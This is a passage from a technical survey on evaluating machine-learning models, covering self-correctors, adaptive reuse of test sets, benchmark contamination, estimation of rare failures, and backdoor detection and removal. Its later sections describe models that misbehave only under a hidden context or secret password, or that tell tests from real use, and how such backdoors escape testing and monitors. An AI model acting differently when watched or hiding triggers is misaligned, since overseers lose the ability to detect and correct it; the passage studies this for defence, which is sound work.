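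### Correcting a model with its own answers

Old labels may become useful again if the evaluator can run the model on new, unlabelled inputs and on others it chooses. A hospital, for example, receives new scans every day, well before anyone diagnoses them.

A model can match all the old labels and be very close to a class C that contains the correct rule, yet still be wrong on about half of all inputs. This can happen if it follows the correct rule on the labelled examples and a different function from C everywhere else. Checking the old labels and then using property testing to check closeness to C would not catch the error.

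Talwar instead uses a *self-corrector*, a tool that Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld introduced for checking computer programs. If the model is close to some function g in C, a self-corrector works out g(x) by running the model on inputs other than x. The standard example is a linear function of yes/no attributes, which is one of the parities described earlier, with outputs 0 (even) and 1 (odd) instead of +1 and −1. For an input x, the self-corrector works as follows:

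1. Choose a random input r, and let r′ be the input that differs from x in exactly the attributes present in r.
2. Run the model on r and r′. Record 0 if the outputs are the same and 1 if they differ.
3. Repeat with new choices of r and take the more common result.

For a linear function g, comparing g(r) with g(r′) in this way always gives g(x). If all inputs are equally likely, r and r′ are each uniformly random. So if the model differs from g on 2% of inputs, each round gives g(x) with probability at least 96%.

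Suppose there are 100 attributes, and a model has memorized 1,000 labelled examples but follows the wrong linear function g on all other inputs. There are about 10³⁰ inputs, so the self-corrector will almost certainly never run the model on a memorized one. It therefore computes g(x) for each labelled x. Two different linear functions disagree on half of all inputs, so about 500 of the labels will differ from g(x), and the evaluator can tell that the model learned the wrong function without collecting new labels.

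If g matches the labels, the evaluator still has to measure how often the model differs from g on fresh unlabelled inputs. If they differ on 2% of them, the model's error is about 2%. For d attributes, this method takes on the order of d/α² labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones, up to logarithmic factors. The evaluator needs enough labels to identify the correct function. Otherwise, the developer could choose at random among the functions that fit the labels, and the evaluator couldn't tell whether the choice was right.

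With that many labels, the evaluator could learn the function instead of evaluating the model. But if some labels are wrong, learning a linear function is believed to be computationally hard, while evaluation stays fast. Talwar proves a similar result for k-juntas when the inputs are close to uniform. All these results require the correct rule to belong to a known class with a suitable self-corrector, and nobody has one for diagnosing scans.

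Talwar compares self-correction to shuffling the options in multiple-choice questions. In an earlier study, shuffling significantly lowered the scores of several models. A model that has memorized "C" as the answer to a question will probably get it wrong when the correct option moves to A.

### Asking one test set many questions

A test set that never leaks can still become unreliable through reuse. In *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2014) study an analyst who asks k questions about a distribution, such as "What is this model's error?" Someone else holds n examples and answers each question to within α. If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, an n on the order of (log k)/α² is enough. The problem is harder when the questions are *adaptive*, meaning the analyst can use earlier answers to choose later questions.

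Suppose the labels of 10,000 test examples are coin tosses, so no model can be right about more than half of new examples. A developer submits 1,001 models that guess at random, and nearly all score within one percentage point of 50%. The developer reverses the outputs of those that scored below 50%, then combines all the models by majority vote. The combined model scores about 60% on the test set but still 50% on new examples. With 10,001 models, the test score would be about 79%.

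When the answers are exact averages over the n examples, about n questions can cause serious errors. Adding random noise to each answer raises that number to about n². The noise makes the answers *differentially private*, meaning that changing any one example barely affects the probability of any answer. The analyst therefore learns little about individual examples and can't easily choose a question whose average over them differs much from its average over the population.

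*Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs far fewer examples when α is small. The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Examples | For k = 1 million, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh examples for every adaptive question | k/α² | 10 billion |
| Adding noise, earlier bound | √k/α² | 10 million |
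| Method of Gribelyuk and colleagues | √k/α + 1/α² | 110,000 |
| All questions fixed in advance | 1/α² | 10,000 |

The new bound nearly matches the known lower bound. For a fixed α, n examples can still answer only about n² questions.

Steinke and Ullman (2014) proved in *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* that no efficient algorithm can answer substantially more than n² adaptive questions if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and much of cryptography relies on them.

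The proof shows how an analyst can find out which inputs are in the test set. It adapts a method for tracing pirated films, in which a company gives each customer a slightly different copy. Each question assigns a value to every possible input, encrypted so that the algorithm can read only the values for its own n examples. Its answers must therefore depend on those values, and after about n² questions the analyst can tell which inputs affected the answers. The analyst then asks for the average of a function that is 1 on the test examples and 0 elsewhere. This average is 1 on the test set but may be close to 0 in the population.

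With unlimited computing time, Dwork and colleagues could answer a number of questions nearly exponential in n, provided there are not too many possible inputs. Their method takes time proportional to the number of possible inputs, so it is infeasible even for 100 yes/no attributes. Steinke and Ullman prove that the n² limit applies even with unlimited computing time if each input has on the order of n² attributes.

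Knowing something about the distribution can remove the limit. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (Huh, 2026) gives an efficient method that needs a number of examples growing only as log k. It requires a known reference distribution, and no input may be more than a fixed number of times as likely under the true distribution as under the reference. This holds, for instance, when the evaluator can generate realistic inputs and only the rule for labelling them is unknown.

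Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) show in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that rounding a competition's scores instead of adding noise cannot always prevent overfitting. If the answers involve no randomness, an analyst with unlimited computing power can force a large error with only about n log n questions. Against analysts with limited computing power, noise from a pseudorandom generator is enough under standard assumptions, so the result matters more for theory than for practical competitions.

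### Reused image benchmarks

These limits describe the worst case, and the damage in practice varies. Dwork and colleagues point to competitions run by the company Kaggle, where entrants repeatedly have their models scored on one test set and the organizers use another for the final result. Comparing the two sets of scores often reveals significant overfitting.

Image benchmarks have held up better. Researchers had used ImageNet and CIFAR-10 heavily for almost a decade when *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) collected new test images for both, closely following the original procedures. Accuracy fell on the new images, but models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too. Each additional point of accuracy on the old test set corresponded to more than one point on the new one, so later models lost less accuracy than earlier ones. Overfitting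 to the old images should have had the opposite effect. The paper concludes that accuracy fell because the new images were slightly harder.

One explanation, from *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), is that different models tend to make the same mistakes. Researchers can then use a test set to compare many more models reliably than they could if the mistakes were unrelated. The paper also cites an argument that researchers extract less information from a test set if they only check whether a model beats the previous best.

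A researcher choosing between two methods needs only a reliable ranking, but a hospital needs to know how many patients a classifier will misdiagnose. For the hospital, the fall in accuracy on slightly different images may matter more than how the models rank.

### Leaked language-model benchmarks

Language models can absorb test questions from their training data, which is called *contamination*. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test made of 500 problems from public software projects. OpenAI got its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to each reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Gemini did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID number.

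Contamination helped models pass badly designed tests. One problem required a parameter called "edit_only" that its description did not mention, but GPT-5.2 recalled the parameter from the software's later history. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark. *SWE Atlas* (2026) notes that Anthropic instead screened several such benchmarks for memorized problems and left those problems out of the main scores for Claude Opus 4.7.

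Contamination may leave rankings mostly unchanged if it affects all models about equally. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) compared the scores of 47 public models on four benchmarks with their scores on reworded versions of the same questions. The rankings from the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. The method could detect cheating, because a model deliberately trained on one benchmark's test questions fell 17 places on the reworded version. But the public models were from older families, such as Llama 3 and Qwen1.5, and the method missed models trained on the reworded questions.

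Whether rewording test problems exposes contamination depends on what the model has learned. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on data that included up to 3,162 copies of a mathematics test. With ten copies or fewer, the models did little better than uncontaminated ones, but at about 100 copies their scores jumped. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the scores fell to almost zero, which showed that the models had memorized the text of the solutions.

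*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) tested a different kind of leak. Each programming task had four possible answers, and only a secret fact determined which was correct. Models trained on these facts scored 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points higher than models trained on the facts for other tasks. They kept a similar advantage when Singh reworded the tasks, because the leaked fact still gave the answer.

Training data may also contain test problems in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026) searched the public training data of the language model Olmo 3 for such duplicates. They found at least one for every problem in the programming benchmark MBPP and for 76% of the problems in another, CodeForces. None of the standard filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

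They then trained models on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. They mixed these into other data at about 4 items in 10,000, the rate they estimated for real training data. Scores on the other half of the questions rose by 10 to 11 points. In related experiments, such gains mostly didn't extend to similar benchmarks. The comparison for MuSR is weak evidence, though, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the other benchmark.

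The models had become better at MuSR questions, including ones they had never seen, so fresh questions in the same style would not reveal this problem. Their scores accurately estimate how well they answer that kind of question, but overstate how well they reason about anything else.

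## Failures too rare for a test set to show

A developer who keeps a test set secret and uses it only once avoids leaks and overuse, but the test can still be too small to reveal a rare failure. Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of inputs, independently each time. It passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn equals ln 20, or about 3. So after n tests with no failures, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

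For n = 10,000, the limit is 0.03%. A system that people use 100 million times a day could pass this test and still fail 30,000 times a day. To show that it fails at most once a day on average, the developer would need 300 million tests without a failure, which is equivalent to three days of use.

A learning guarantee is no substitute, because it allows any errors as long as the total error rate is at most ε. With ε = 0.01, a system used 100 million times a day may fail a million times a day, and the guarantee does not limit how serious each failure is. If the class has VC dimension d = 1,000,000, learning to an error of one in 100 million takes on the order of 10¹⁴ examples. Checking takes hundreds of thousands of times fewer examples, but still more than most developers can collect.

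### Behaviour that depends on a hidden context

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (February 2026), Srivastava studied a model that behaves badly only in a context that tests seldom include. A hidden yes/no variable inside the model depends on the input, and the model gives exactly the same outputs as a safe model unless this variable is "yes". Let t be the probability of "yes" in testing, u the larger probability of "yes" in use, and Δ the difference in average loss between the "yes" and "no" contexts.

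One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that fails whenever it snows. Suppose it snows on one test drive in 100,000 but on half of a customer's drives. A test of 10,000 drives has a 90% chance of including no snow. Without snow, the developer sees the same results as for a car that never fails, and must give both cars the same estimated failure rate. On the customer's drives, their true failure rates are 50% and 0%, so the estimate is at least 25 percentage points off for one of them. The rule of three holds only for the test roads, where the car fails on fewer than 0.03% of drives.

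For a *passive* evaluator, who draws n random tests, Srivastava proves that the average error of any estimate of the loss in use is, for at least one of the two models, at least

(uΔ/4) × (1 − t)ⁿ.

This is about 11 percentage points in the example. The bound stays large until n approaches 1/t, when the tests begin to include the hidden context.

Testers who think of snow can look for it deliberately. An *adaptive* evaluator may choose any input, using the model's earlier answers as a guide. For this case, Srivastava hides the context by letting a random function decide which inputs belong to it. Each new input then belongs to the context with probability t, however the evaluator chooses it, so n queries find the context with probability at most nt. The bound becomes (tΔ/4) × (1 − nt).

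This result is much weaker because t has replaced u. A randomly chosen set of inputs makes up about the same share of real use as of testing, so the bad behaviour is now rare in both. With t = 1/100,000, n = 10,000 and Δ = 1, the bound is only about two in a million. The adaptive bound is therefore something like the rule of three for evaluators who choose their own questions. They can't rule out failure rates far below 1/n, but at 100 million uses a day, a rate of one in 100,000 still means 1,000 failures a day.

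Srivastava uses a secret key to make the context common in use but rare in testing. Each input has two parts, a message and a password, and the model misbehaves only if applying a certain function to the password gives the message. The function is easy to compute but hard to reverse without the key. In testing, a random password almost never fits. In use, somebody with the key attaches the right password to every message, so the model always misbehaves. An evaluator with limited computing power and no key can't tell this model from a safe one.

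The result holds only if the evaluator can't compute the function. Otherwise, the evaluator could pick a password, compute the matching message, and trigger the behaviour. Someone who can read the model's code may be able to do this. The barrier also depends more on secrecy than on computational difficulty, because a single fixed password of 128 random bits would be just as impossible to guess, even with unlimited computing power. The one-way function adds a different password for each message, so an evaluator who sees one in use can't reuse it with another message.

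Srivastava notes that the models in these proofs are worst cases, and that typical trained models may not behave like this.

### Reading the hidden context from inside

An evaluator with access to the weights could train a *probe*, a small program that reads the model's internal activations and reports whether the hidden variable is "yes". Srivastava defines the probe's quality γ as its accuracy on "yes" inputs plus its accuracy on "no" inputs, minus 1. To estimate the loss in use to within r, with a probability of failure of at most η, the paper states that

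18 ln(12/η)/(γ²r²)

samples from real use are enough, along with as many from testing. If the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, γ is 0.8, and for r = η = 0.05 the formula gives about 62,000 of each.

The bound no longer depends on t, mainly because the evaluator now has samples from real use. If the evaluator can score the model's behaviour on those samples, about 740 are enough to estimate the average loss with the same precision, without a probe. A probe could help if scoring is difficult, for example because the harm appears only months later. The evaluator would then have to learn from the tests how badly the model behaves in the hidden context. With t = 1/100,000, that context appears an average of 0.6 times in 62,000 tests, while the probe wrongly flags about 6,200 of those tests.

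The paper's correction for the probe's mistakes is also wrong. Suppose the hidden context makes up 10% of real use, the model always fails there and never elsewhere, and the probe is again 90% accurate on both kinds of input. The true failure rate is 10%, but Srivastava's estimate approaches 1.2% as the number of samples grows.

The most doubtful assumption is that such a probe exists and that the evaluator knows its accuracy. To measure how often the probe recognizes the hidden context, the evaluator needs examples that contain that context, but the probe was used because such examples are hard to find. Researchers can practise on models deliberately trained to hide something, but the audits of hidden objectives described earlier worked much less well on some of these models than on others.

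The hidden context could be that the model classifies its input as real use rather than a test. Srivastava cites earlier research as evidence that some models can distinguish the two. Held-out testing assumes that test inputs and real inputs come from the same distribution, and a model that can distinguish them breaks this assumption. If it misbehaves only when it correctly classifies an input as real use, t is 0 and u is 1, so no number of tests will reveal the behaviour.

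### Estimating failures that no test has shown

One response is to test on a much wider range of inputs, so that any input the model could receive in use has at least a tiny probability of appearing. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, suggest this for models that behave well only when they detect signs of training. The evaluator then has to estimate failure probabilities far below 1/n.

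Wu and Hilton tested ways of doing this on language models with one, two or four layers. The inputs were random sequences of words or characters, and the rare event was a particular token (a word or part of a word) being the model's top choice to come next. By running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, they found tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They let each estimation method run the model only about 65,000 times, so ordinary sampling would usually have missed the event.

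Two of their methods use *importance sampling*. The evaluator draws inputs from an altered distribution that makes the event more common, then gives each occurrence less weight. Suppose one input in a million causes a failure, and the altered distribution makes those inputs 10,000 times as likely. Among 1,000 samples, about ten will fail. Each counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, so the estimate is about 0.001 failures per 1,000 samples, or one in a million. To build the altered distribution, the methods search for words that push the model towards the target token.

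This method fails if the search finds no failing input. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. So they also tried *activation extrapolation*, which estimates the probability of failure from the model's internal activations without finding a failing input. It splits the final activations for each input into two parts, then combines each first part with every second part. About 65,000 inputs produce 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that would give the target token. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent.

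The table shows the typical factor by which each method's estimates were wrong, calculated from the average squared errors that Wu and Hilton report on a logarithmic scale.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Recombining activations | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Importance sampling, each position separately | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, random walk through inputs | 6 | 6 | 5 |

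Even the best method was typically wrong by a factor of about five on the largest model. These figures also overstate the methods' accuracy, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that a real evaluator wouldn't have those probabilities. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimated zero for the rarest tokens, while recombining activations tended to give estimates that were too high.

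Parulekar and Liu's own method approaches the rare event in steps. It starts with many sets of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, copies them, shifts the copies slightly at random and repeats. If half survive each round, 30 rounds reach an event with a probability of about one in a billion. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, recombination did better because it tends to overestimate, which an evaluator looking for catastrophic failures might prefer. Parulekar and Liu warn that some of the activations their method reaches may not correspond to any real text, and that the estimates don't certify that a model is safe.

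An evaluator may not need to run the model. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts with the distribution of the inputs and uses the weights to estimate how the activations are distributed in each layer. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation, sometimes by a factor of over 100, and its advantage was greater for rarer events. But the networks were untrained, with random weights, and the inputs were Gaussian. A trained network might contain a specific mechanism that recognizes a trigger, and nobody has shown that the method would account for it.

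### Rare answers to ordinary questions

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question may get a safe answer thousands of times and then a harmful one. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

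Angell and colleagues estimate these probabilities by importance sampling. They alter the model's activations to make it less likely to refuse, collect answers from the altered model, and weight each one by how much less likely the original model was to write it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers; 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method also produced estimates below one in a million, but the comparison sample of 10,000 answers was too small to check them.

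Small changes in wording had large effects. For one request, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% after another model rephrased it. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond to users who word the request differently. The method also requires access to the weights and relies on another language model to judge which answers are harmful.

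In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of questions to predict how risky the worst question in a much larger set will be. They measure the probability that each question in the small set produces a bad answer, then look at how this probability rises among the ten riskiest. On a suitable scale, a question's risk plotted against its rarity is roughly a straight line, which they extend to the larger set. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across a wider range of set sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, and 34% of the forecasts were too low.

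These forecasts assume that the test questions and the questions asked in real use come from the same distribution, and that risk increases smoothly towards the rarest questions. A model that responds to a secret password violates the second assumption, because its answers to all other questions don't reveal what the password does.

### Flagging a bad input when it arrives

A monitor that runs while people use the model has a different task. It doesn't have to find the rare inputs in advance or estimate how common they are. It only has to decide whether the input it has just received is one of them. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to align AI systems with human interests, compared the difficulty of this task with that of learning. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe it as a game between an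 attacker and a defender:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from a class.
2. A random draw from the distribution selects one input, the *trigger*.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class. It must give a different output from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of the distribution.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or f* with the trigger. The defender can read the function's full description and run it on random inputs, and must say which case it is.

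The attacker must choose f before seeing the trigger. Suppose each function in the class outputs 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew the trigger could choose f to output 1 on it and f* to output 1 on some other input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would almost always see a random function from the class and a random input with output 0, and could only guess.

Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing time loses, at best, with probability on the order of dε, capped at one half, where d is the VC dimension of the class. Defence therefore works when ε is far below 1/d. A rarer fault (smaller ε) is easier to defend against, even though a test set is less likely to reveal it.

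To predict what the output on the suspicious input should be, the defender runs the function it received on about 1/(5ε) random inputs and learns from the results. Even if the function is f*, there is about an 80% chance that f and f* agree on all of these random inputs, in which case the prediction is based entirely on correct outputs. The defender repeats this many times with new random inputs, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and raises the alarm if the vote disagrees with the function's actual output on the suspicious input.

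For d = 1,000,000 and ε = one in a billion, the defender loses about 1.5% of the time. The vote needs hundreds of predictions, and each prediction takes 200 million runs of the function. These runs require no human labels, but the best known prediction method for general classes also takes exponential time.

No defender can do much better if the distribution is uniform over d points that the class can label in every possible way. The attacker changes the label of one point, so ε is 1/d. Every labelling belongs to the class, so the defender has no more reason to suspect the new one than the old one.

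### When defence is easier than learning

Every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable when ε is small enough, because the defender can use the learning algorithm to make the predictions. Christiano and colleagues prove that the reverse is false in a model of computation where every program can consult the same huge table of random bits. Their class contains 2ⁿ functions on n-bit inputs, and each function reads its outputs from a different part of the table. A learner can't predict the output on a new input from the outputs it has seen. But any two of the functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker can't find an f* that is close to f, and the defender wins automatically.

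Defence can remain easy even when the rules let the attacker change the function. Suppose each function may also have one exception, an input whose output is written into the function's description. The attacker can use the exception to change the output on the trigger, but the defender can read the description and check whether the input is the exception. The class is still as hard to learn as before. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a similar example exists without the shared table, but they don't know of a natural class that is efficiently defendable and not efficiently learnable.

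Defence is faster than learning for a natural class, decision trees on uniformly random yes/no attributes. The defender follows the input through the tree to its *leaf*, the end point that gives the output, and flags the input if it took too many questions to get there.

For example, suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the defender allows up to 20 questions. A random input reaches any particular leaf beyond that depth with probability at most 1/2²¹, so it reaches one of them with probability at most 1,000/2²¹, or about 0.05%. False alarms are therefore rare. Now suppose the trigger reaches its leaf after a questions in the original tree and b in the altered one. All inputs that give the same answers to those questions reach the same two leaves, so the trees differ on all of them. These inputs make up at least 1/2^(a+b) of the total. If the trees differ on less than 1/2⁴⁰ of inputs,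 about one in a trillion, then a + b must be more than 40, so a or b must be more than 20. Relative to the original tree, the trigger is a random input, so a is almost certainly 20 or less. That means b is almost certainly more than 20, and the defender notices that the trigger needed too many questions.

This takes a single evaluation of the tree, whereas any learning algorithm for such trees needs many examples. The defender succeeds by examining how the function computed its answer, which Christiano and colleagues call a *mechanistic* defence.

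### Functions that no fast defender can protect

For general circuits of polynomial size, efficient defence is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. An attacker can scramble a circuit's description so that a defender with limited computing time can do hardly better than guess whether the circuit's output on the given input has been changed, even if the attacker changed only that output. With unlimited time, the defender would nearly always answer correctly for such a small change, so the obstacle is computation rather than data, as with some of the testing problems described earlier.

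Simple mechanistic defences can fail even without deliberate scrambling. A defender might look for parts of a circuit that receive an unusual combination of signals. This method would miss the trigger in a formula found by Thomas Read, because each component of the formula receives each possible combination of signals on at least one eighth of random inputs. The trigger becomes visible when the formula is written in an equivalent form, so a defender might have to rewrite a function before inspecting it.

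Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for a model that cooperates in training and misbehaves when it detects that training is over. The analogy is imperfect because the inputs that trigger such a model depend on its training and design, not on a random draw. A defence that works by learning might then fail, since a similar learning process produced the misbehaviour, so they consider mechanistic defences more promising. They also think ordinary training is unlikely to produce the deliberate scrambling used in their proof, though it may produce networks that are hard to interpret. Unlike the defender in the game, a developer has access to the whole training process, which is an advantage.

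### Removing a fault without finding it

A defender can sometimes make a trigger harmless without detecting it. To find the output for an input x, the self-corrector for linear functions described earlier runs the model on random inputs instead of on x. If x is a trigger, the defender almost certainly never runs the model on it, and so gets the correct output without learning whether x was a trigger.

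*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) developed this kind of defence, according to Christiano and colleagues. The defender can only run the suspect model and has to produce labels that are accurate on average. The paper gives efficient methods for cases where the correct rule is almost linear or almost polynomial. If a few parities have large weights in the rule, the defender can produce an entire clean model instead of correcting one input at a time.

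This approach can work even if nobody can detect the fault by inspecting the model. Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022, under cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can plant a backdoor in some kinds of model so that no efficient test can distinguish the altered model from the original, even with full access to the weights. They also showed that a defender can remove backdoors that rely on small changes to an input if the model satisfies a smoothness condition. In each case, the defender must know something about the structure of the correct rule or of the model.
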